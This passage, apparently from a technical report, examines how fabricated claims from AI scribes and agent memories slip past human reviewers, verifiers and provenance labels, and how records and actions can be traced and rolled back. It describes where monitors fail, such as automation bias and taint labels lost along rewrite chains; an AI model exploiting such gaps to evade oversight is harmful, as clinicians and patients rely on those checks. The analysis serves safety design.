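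The paper concedes that some errors will get through. It estimates their rate by multiplying the layers' miss rates, which assumes that the layers fail independently. Verifiers often miss the same errors, so the true rate is probably higher.

Even the mechanical part of a guarantee needs testing. Wang's filter was supposed to admit only entries with an exact quotation from the source text. About 62,000 stored entries have no quotation, and a later search of the source text did not find the quotations for another 536,000. Wang attributes the failed searches to quotations from other fields and to the way the search handled quotation marks. If so, many of those quotations are genuine, but the filter still admitted entries that its stated rule should have excluded.

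## Human approval before a record is saved

In many systems, the last safeguard is a person who reads the model's draft and approves it. In a clinic, this is usually the doctor who saw the patient. Finding an invented claim in a note takes much more work than approving the note, which takes one click.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose the draft for the patient with the cough contains "takes ibuprofen regularly". The doctor has to notice that the claim may be wrong, remember or look up what the patient said, and correct the note in the time available. A failure at any of these steps lets the claim into the record, so

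P(caught) = P(noticed) × P(evidence found, if noticed) × P(corrected, if evidence found)

If the three probabilities were 70%, 90% and 95%, the doctor would catch about 60% of invented claims. Perfect access to the evidence would raise this only to about 67%, because the doctor would still overlook 30% of the claims.

Some errors are easy to notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where a scribe turned the drug name "pantoprazole" into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". The cardiologists also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had described their cancer treatment. A plausible claim such as "takes ibuprofen regularly" is harder to notice. Omissions are harder still because, as O'Kane and colleagues point out, the reviewer has to recognise that something is absent.

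Reviewers can also miss evidence that supports a claim. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators compared short texts with the longer descriptions they were based on and marked errors. Experts rechecked a sample of the marked passages and found that slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that annotators marked information as wrong when they could not quickly find it in a long source.

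Reviewers often have little time to check drafts. In simulations cited by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each one. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as when a doctor approves the incorrect statement "takes ibuprofen regularly". They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a doctor overlooks a fabricated claim that the software left unmarked.

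Mostly correct drafts encourage doctors to skip careful checks. At the error rate that Asgari and colleagues found, a doctor would read about 68 sentences, or more than two notes, for every unsupported sentence. Most careful checks would find nothing, and a doctor who skipped them would rarely see any consequence. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

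Fluent writing may add to the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but notes that the studies it identified did not test it directly.

The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

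| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures do not apply directly to medical notes, because rating a mammogram takes judgement, whereas a doctor checking a note may simply remember what the patient said.

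*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a much smaller effect. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure appeared to make the errors caused by wrong advice larger, but it did not change how often they occurred.

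The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include ones where the advice was right. The experts had also made their own estimates before seeing the advice, which may have protected them, but a doctor reviewing a scribe's note usually sees the model's version first.

### Tests of people reviewing drafts

Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports on a 2025 study in which primary-care doctors used model-drafted replies to patients' messages. Most of the doctors missed critical mistakes in the drafts, but they may still have caught most of the mistakes. If each doctor had an 80% chance of catching each of five errors, about two thirds would miss at least one (1 − 0.8⁵).

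Professionals miss errors even when finding them is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who planted errors such as omissions, insertions and mix-ups of left and right in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and a group of less senior radiologists and trainees found 80.0%. A doctor signing notes between patients, without knowing they contain errors, would probably find fewer.

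Studies of routine use show how much doctors edit, which is easier to measure than how many errors they miss. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. In the 960 notes with editing data, doctors left 143 (14.9%) unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

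A doctor may have read a note without editing it. The doctors also assessed 356 drafts with a short questionnaire and found no problems in 68% of them, so many notes may have needed no changes. Conversely, a doctor can rewrite half a note for style and leave an invented dose in place.

The doctors reported hallucinations in 41 of the 356 drafts (11.5%) and judged 9 of these potentially serious. They usually assessed the drafts on the day of the visit, while their memory was fresh, but did not compare them with recordings. They may have missed some hallucinations, so the true rate could be higher.

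*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots of model-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. At a New York health system described in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals had an overall utilisation rate of 19.4%. The software also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. Low use shows that clinicians rejected many drafts, but it does not show how many errors they missed in the ones they sent.

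The number of errors found also depends on what the reviewer counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) describes an audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, in which language models reviewed a list of possible errors. Changing only the reviewing model's instructions raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Doctors might respond less strongly to a change in wording, but an instruction to "check the note" leaves them to choose their own standard.

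### Signatures and checks

Official guidance usually leaves the standard for verification open. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, 13 of which address them directly. The direct guidance treats verification by a clinician as the central safeguard, but Atiku concludes that future guidance still needs to define reasonable verification and set aside time for it. The "drafting fiction" is the recurring idea that generated text remains provisional until a clinician reviews and authenticates it.

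OntarioMD, one of the organisations that assessed the scribes, issued guidelines for doctors on reviewing the notes manually. But the Auditor General of Ontario found that the software did not require doctors to sign off that they had reviewed them. She recommended that Supply Ontario require vendors to add a control that enforces this sign-off.

Supply Ontario agreed with the recommendation but committed only to working with vendors "to determine the feasibility" of mandatory confirmation in future scribe procurements. In its response, it did not promise to add the feature to the 20 products already approved, some of which had produced fabricated content in the procurement tests. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), the Auditor General's office follows up on its recommendations after two and five years.

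A mandatory attestation would make clear who is responsible for a note and might remind some doctors to read it. But it would keep invented claims out of records only if it changed how doctors review notes, and the signature is the same whether a doctor compared the note with the transcript or only glanced at it.

A signature can even end the opportunity for a check, if the clinic then deletes the recording and transcript.

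Experience with other medical software suggests testing compulsory steps before relying on them. Some hospitals let staff open only one patient's record at a time, to prevent orders for the wrong patient. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* reports that a randomised trial and several other studies found no reduction in such errors. Staff described risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's login. Doctors could likewise start clicking a compulsory confirmation box without reading it.

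### Showing the source beside each claim

A review screen can place the transcript passage "some ibuprofen for a few days" beside the drafted claim "takes ibuprofen regularly", so the doctor sees the mismatch without searching the transcript. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. Explanations can otherwise increase over-reliance, so the passage has to make the claim easier to check, not just look well founded.

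Showing sources has had mixed results. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026), a guided layout that linked claims to evidence made people more accurate and efficient than a linear layout did. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a similar tool to check answers about scientific papers. They trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited the text about as much. The study attributes this to time pressure, slow software and a complicated interface.

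Reviewers can check answers faster and still miss many errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting the relevant facts cut their time by nearly 25%, to about 47 seconds per answer. With the highlights, they accepted 84% of the right answers but also 45% of the wrong ones.

In a small user study in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight participants often resorted to keyword search when the software showed them no source or an inadequate one. One complained that passages chosen by ordinary retrieval looked more like search results than an explanation of the answer. A screen for medical notes should therefore show the few words that bear on the claim, with enough of the surrounding conversation to reveal a missing "not" or "if".

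### Reviewing only flagged claims

Flags save reviewers time, but a reviewer who reads only flagged claims won't see the unsupported ones the verifier missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims a day, the verifier flagged 400 of the 500 unsupported claims and 475 supported ones. If a reviewer reads only those 875 claims and catches 80% of the unsupported ones, the reviewer approves 80 unsupported claims. The verifier missed another 100, so 180 enter the record each day.

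Reading only the flagged claims gives the same result as reading all 10,000 and catching 64% of the unsupported ones. It takes less than a tenth of the work, which makes it attractive when time is short.

However, automatically rejecting every flagged claim would let in only 100 unsupported claims. Human review of the flags would let in 80 more, but it could restore up to 475 supported claims. To catch more fabricated claims, the reviewer also has to read some claims that the verifier passed, such as every claim in the fields where an error could do the most harm.

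False alarms can also make a reviewer less attentive. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people often stop using an automated aid because of them. When only 7% of flags are correct, as in the earlier example with a better model, a reviewer may start to dismiss flags by habit.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' attention by adding errors to drafts and counting how many they catch, but the errors must be realistic. *Real-World Summarization* gave every annotator one example with a very prominent hallucination. Such a test can identify people who are not reading at all, but it is a poor measure of careful checking, since more than half of the rechecked marks in the same study were mistaken.

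A useful estimate also needs more than a few planted errors. If a doctor misses 4 of 20, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. With 20 misses out of 100, the interval narrows to about 13% to 29%.

Planting errors in live notes is risky because an error the doctor misses could enter the patient's record. The software would have to remove it before filing the note. Simulated consultations avoid this risk, but doctors who know they are taking a test may read more carefully than usual.

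### Requiring the reviewer to enter critical values

Requiring reviewers to type the correct value can make them less attentive. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables in company reports. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This requirement reduced their engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Performance-based pay had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably.

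The participants were members of the public, not doctors checking their own patients' notes. But on most review screens too, approving "ibuprofen 400 mg" takes one click, while correcting it takes several steps.

A better design might require the doctor to enter the value before seeing the model's version. The doctor would then save no effort by approving a wrong value, and the program could compare the two entries. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces over-reliance, though applying this to medical notes is an inference. Entering every sentence this way would take too long, but the method is more practical for allergies, drug names and doses, provided the doctor can also enter "not discussed".

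### When review works

Human review can remove many errors under good conditions. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reduction may be smaller for plausible fabricated claims, because some speech recognition errors, like the "plant care" example, are easy to spot.

Expertise and a stake in the result also seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found this bias with four that did not, all of which had experts doing tasks that resembled their real work. Several of the studies that found it used paid online participants with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. The mammogram experiment shows that experts can have this bias too, but these comparisons suggest that laboratory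 results may exaggerate the problem for a doctor reviewing a familiar patient's note.

That doctor is in a good position to review the claims if the consultation has just ended, the transcript is still available and there are only a few claims to check. A staff member reviewing 875 flagged claims from other people's consultations has no memory of the conversations and can rely only on the evidence on the screen.

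Limiting the number of claims to check can bring routine work closer to the first situation. If a doctor who sees 20 patients a day checks five critical claims per note, with the source beside each, the 100 checks take about 17 minutes at ten seconds each. Some of the five should come from the plan section of the note, where Asgari and colleagues found serious unsupported sentences most often.

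## Tracing and reversing what was written

Some unsupported claims get past the verifier, the write gate and the reviewer. The harm they do depends on how long they stay in the record and how far they spread.

### How many false claims are live

In the example of 10,000 claims a day, the verifier passes 100 unsupported ones. Suppose all 100 enter the record, and each stays there for 30 days on average before somebody corrects it. Once the numbers settle, the record contains about 3,000 live unsupported claims at any time:

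live claims = claims saved per day × average days until correction

Halving either the verifier's miss rate or the time to correction would cut this number to 1,500 (50 × 30 or 100 × 15). Without any corrections, it would pass 36,000 within a year.

A rough estimate of the damage needs two more factors:

harm per day = live claims × uses per claim per day × harm per use

If a person or program uses each live claim once every ten days, 3,000 claims are used 300 times a day. If one use in 200 makes a patient's treatment worse, that is 1.5 cases a day. Both rates are invented. A clinic could estimate the number of uses from its access logs, but the harm per use is much harder to measure and differs greatly between a claim about an allergy and one about a holiday.

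Halving the miss rate reduces damage more reliably than halving the time to correction, because many uses of a record happen soon after it is written. A referral letter may leave the clinic an hour after the doctor signs the note, so correcting the note after 15 days instead of 30 would not change that letter.

The average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose people correct 90 of each day's 100 false claims after 10 days and the other 10 after 210 days. The average is still 30 days, but 2,100 of the 3,000 live claims belong to the slower group. Correcting the easy 90 twice as fast would remove only 450 live claims. Searching for errors that nobody notices, for instance by auditing random entries, could remove more.

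### Provenance and old versions

Provenance lets readers check a claim against its source and helps the clinic find similar errors. If the entry records the model and prompt version that produced it, the clinic can list every other claim from the same model and prompt version and check those about medication.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a layout for agent memory in which each entry has an identifier, a writer, a time, a list of the entries it came from and a digital signature. Each entry also has hashes of the source and of the text the model received. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. It can show that a transcript is unaltered, but nobody can recover the transcript from it, so a clinic that deletes its transcripts needs to store the supporting quotation along with the hash.

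A correction should add a new version and leave the old one in place, marked as withdrawn. Kumiho, a memory system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, never changes a stored revision. A movable tag marks the current revision, and ordinary searches skip outdated ones. Maxwell's software enforces a similar rule inside the database, which rejects changes to saved rows and deletions of them.

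*PACMI* (2026), a design for withdrawing agent memories, argues for keeping old entries because a superseded record is still the correct answer to a question about the past. If the patient later has a stomach bleed, an investigator will want to know what the pharmacist saw in March, including anything false.

Removing an error by restoring a copy saved before it happened can also erase later work. For example, restoring Monday's copy of a patient's record would delete Tuesday's blood results. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a program edit small text files and then tried different ways to reverse the edit. In all eight tests where somebody else had since changed the file, restoring the saved copy erased that change. Another method compared the versions and removed only the program's edit, which preserved later changes to other paragraphs. If both edits affected the same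 line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

### Recording which claims came from which

*Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a study of cleaning up knowledge that agents have stored, points out that versioned stores can return to any past state but do not track dependencies between items. To find what else depends on a false entry, the system has to record the parents of each new entry, meaning the entries it was derived from.

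Identifying a text's parents, the items it was derived from, is difficult because a model's citations do not reliably show what it used. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compared two rules for identifying them. The broad rule counts everything the model received as a parent, and the narrow rule counts only the three items most similar to the new text. The researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote summaries and facts from those conversations. They then erased the messages containing the secrets, along with everything the rule being tested traced back to those messages.

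An attacker with all the remaining files and keys could still learn something about 13 of the secrets under the narrow rule, and about none under the broad rule. When the system erased only the messages, the attacker recovered 67. Ameur and colleagues studied privacy, but a false claim would spread through the same summaries.

The broad rule has a cost, because it also removes entries that the model wrote with the withdrawn message in view but without using it. If an entry has f messages behind it and the system withdraws a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing the entry is

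1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

With 1% of messages withdrawn, an entry based on 4 messages has a 4% chance of removal, and one based on 180 has an 84% chance. In the experiment, withdrawing 1% of messages removed 3.8% of entries when the model wrote from four messages at a time. It removed 73.0% when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, which put about 180 messages behind an average entry. (Some entries had far fewer, which is why the loss was below 84%.)

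After the withdrawal, the session writer's score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100, then returned to 27.9 once the model had rewritten the affected summaries from the surviving messages. The version that used four messages at a time started higher, at 31.8, and lost only about a point. A clinic that wants traceable records should therefore have the model write each claim from a few lines of the transcript where possible.

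### Withdrawing an invented diagnosis

Suppose the note for the patient with the cough lists COPD, a chronic lung disease that nobody mentioned. Other programs use the entry over the next few weeks, until the patient asks why COPD is in her records.

| Item | Built from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "COPD" in the note | No source | Withdraw it and keep the old version, marked as wrong |
| Summary: "COPD, high blood pressure" | The note and the medication list | Rebuild it without COPD |
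| Referral letter to a lung clinic | The summary | Send a correction and, if she still needs the referral, a new letter |
| Billing code for COPD | The note | Send the insurer a corrected claim |
| Reminder for a flu vaccination | The COPD entry or her age, either of which is enough | Keep it, because of her age |

The clinic should take all five items out of use before deciding which to keep. It can then restore the reminder, rebuild the summary, and write any new letter from the rebuilt summary.

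This order follows *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested the method on the stored histories of software agents. When a stored item was deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a change to a tool, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available for use. The new method left none, which the researchers note is a result of its design, since it blocks everything that the derivation record connects to the faulty item. Repairing items without blocking them first took about half as long, but left all of them in use in the meantime.

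The result depends on a complete record of which items were derived from which. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links from that record, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. These figures are close to what one would expect if each affected item were at the end of a chain of 19 links, all of which had to be on record (1 − 0.99¹⁹ = 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62%). In a clinic, a doctor who reads the summary and types "known COPD" into a new note leaves the same kind of gap, because no link between the two is recorded. *MemTX* (2026), another repair design, also acknowledges that it never repairs an unrecorded derivation.

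Withdrawal can also remove too much. *Keep Your Receipts* warns that deleting everything downstream of a faulty source destroys items that another source still supports, such as the vaccination reminder. It proposes storing alternative sets of evidence with each item, each sufficient by itself. For summaries, where one evidence record had to cover several sentences, the records were wrong about two thirds of the time, mostly because they kept content that no longer had support. Rebuilding a summary is therefore safer than relying on its evidence record. *MemTX* also handles summaries separately, revoking single claims but quarantining summaries until the system has rebuilt them from the surviving sources.

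Another design, *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), traces a faulty memory through later claims and actions, leaves alone those with independent support, and repeats only the affected steps. Designs of this kind need links between memories and the claims and actions that depend on them. In *PACMI*'s benchmark, the links came from annotation. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has a model extract them from dialogue, which is closer to real use, but the model can miss some.

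### Undoing actions

Correcting the record does not recall a referral letter that has already been sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world, because the two need different kinds of rollback.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed one of the earlier systems for reversing a model's actions. They argued that results are often easier to judge than proposed actions, so their system lets the model act before a person checks the result. It limits the risk with an undo function and, when undoing is impossible, with damage confinement, which restricts what the model can reach. For example, a user might let the model read email but not send it, because an email can be unsent only for a short time.

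GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. It can keep the change in an open transaction until the user decides whether the database should complete or cancel it as a whole. This is dependable but slower, and other users may have to wait. Alternatively, it can save the change immediately and have the model write a command that reverses it. That command may be wrong. GoEX can test it on a small database, but the model writes that database too. Developers who need a guarantee can supply their own reversing commands and allow only actions that have one.

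Patil and colleagues present a design but report no measurements of how well it works. They argue that checking afterwards is easier, as tasting a cake is easier than judging its recipe. This argument is weaker for records than for other tasks, because "takes ibuprofen regularly" is the same sentence before and after the system saves it, and just as hard to recognise as false.

When an action has no exact undo, the usual substitute is a compensating action, which makes up for the original as far as possible. For example, a clinic cannot unsend a letter, but it can send a correction. The idea comes from the saga pattern, a 1987 database method by Garcia-Molina and Salem that splits a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating step. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on a system for preventing risky actions, describes two successors for language models. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions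 when it builds the plan and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them.

Compensation follows the opposite order from rebuilding. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reverses dependent actions before the actions they depend on. The clinic would therefore cancel the patient's appointment at the lung clinic before withdrawing the referral that led to it.

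Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have recorded that state in full, whoever restores it must already have permission to do so, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. A medical note stops meeting the last condition as soon as another organisation reads it.

They also sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and 31 exactly restorable. The labels are drafts. One author reviewed the labels for 148 tools with AI suggestions, agreed with 75, and rated most of the remaining 73 tools as harder to reverse than labelled.

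Because many actions are irreversible, it helps to delay their effects. *Cordon* (2026) holds the effects of an agent's tools in a transaction, so they can be canceled before they become final. In 15 trials on prepared failures without a live model, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. Computing time is therefore a minor part of the delay when people take days to notice an error. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions in advance by whether compensation is possible, and requiring explicit permission when it is not.

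Few systems have any of these functions. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 27 offer some form of rollback. These include works that restore a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task or reverse an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest of the three.

### Where reversal stops

The clinic can't control the hospital's copy of the COPD letter. It can send a correction if it has logged where the letter went, but the hospital has to find its own copies and anything its staff derived from them. If the correction arrives as a separate document, the original letter may still be searchable.

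A correction also cannot reverse decisions people have already made. If a doctor has prescribed an inhaler or an insurer has raised the patient's premium, somebody has to review that decision separately. The derivation record can at least show who received the false claim and when.

Privacy law can conflict with keeping old versions. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have personal data erased "without undue delay". One of its exceptions covers data that the law requires an organisation to keep, which can include medical records. A clinic therefore has to know which rule covers an entry before deciding whether to mark it as wrong or erase it.

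Erasing information is also hard in a system that keeps a history. Ameur and colleagues asked the memory system mem0 to delete its memories about three planted secrets. The visible memories disappeared, but all three secrets were still in the files, partly because mem0 keeps the text of deleted memories in a history database. Their method encrypts each entry with a key computed from the keys of the entries it came from. Destroying the key of one message makes everything derived from it unreadable, even in backups, but doesn't affect copies that had already left the system.

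All these repairs begin only when somebody notices an error. If nobody ever questions the COPD entry, a perfect derivation record will sit unused.

### Limits set in advance

An organisation can limit the damage from errors it has not yet found by introducing changes in small batches. Suppose a faulty prompt update, applied to every note, raises the number of unsupported claims entering a clinic's records from 100 a day to 1,000, and the clinic notices after three days. The updated prompt would have produced 3,000 unsupported claims by then, but only 150 if the clinic had applied it to 5% of notes. Small batches make small problems harder to detect, however. If the update raised the rate by half, the 5% batch would contain seven or eight unsupported claims a day instead of five, which would be hard to tell from chance variation.

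Delayed release keeps claims inside the clinic before other organisations receive them. If people correct 20% of false claims within two days, a two-day delay stops that 20% from leaving the clinic, but only if someone looks at the notes in that time. Urgent referrals and allergy warnings cannot wait, so the delay suits routine letters and bills.

A cap on writes limits how much one malfunction can change. If an agent may alter at most 50 records before a person reviews the results, the clinic will have at most 50 records to check after a fault. The cap does not prevent errors made while the agent is changing a normal number of records. Restricting access also limits the damage. GoEX gives the model only the passwords for services that the user's request mentions, so a request to send a Slack message does not give the model access to the user's bank account.

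The most useful limit may be a rule that claims written by a model cannot serve as evidence for new ones. Without it, false claims that are already in the record can produce more. Suppose each live false claim leads to c new ones a day, and people correct each claim, including the new ones, after T days on average. If the model independently adds λ false claims a day, the number live settles at

λT / (1 − cT)

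If 100 false claims enter the record each day (λ = 100), each stays live for 30 days (T = 30), and each leads to a new false claim every 100 days on average (c = 0.01), the record contains about 4,300 false claims, compared with 3,000 if claims did not spread. Halving the miss rate reduces this to about 2,100. Halving the time to correction reduces it further, to about 1,800, because the claims have less time to spread. If T reached 100 days, the number would grow without limit. A strict rule against using model-written claims as evidence would bring c close to zero.

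The rule is hard to apply in a clinic where a model drafts most notes. If a doctor's signature makes a draft acceptable as evidence, any invented claim the doctor overlooked becomes acceptable too. If a signature isn't enough, and the clinic has deleted the transcripts, hardly any evidence remains. Storing the patient's exact words with each claim solves much of this problem, because a later model can then cite "some ibuprofen for a few days" instead of the note's interpretation.

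Ouyang and Hou offer a less strict version. In their system, an entry derived from an untrusted source keeps the untrusted label even after a model rewrites it. An agent may read the entry but may not use it to justify a sensitive action such as a payment. In a clinic, an assistant could show "COPD" to a doctor as an unconfirmed entry but could not use it to write a referral or a bill.

The label passes from one entry to the next only if the estimated influence between them is above a threshold, so it can get lost along a chain of rewrites. In one of their simulations, the influence is 0.9 at the first step and falls by 30% at each later step, reaching 0.22 at the fifth. A threshold of 0.30 would lose the label at that point. The labels were designed to stop deliberate attacks, and the main tests used scripted attacks without real model calls, so it is still unclear how well the labels would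 follow an ordinary invented claim through a clinic's summaries and letters.
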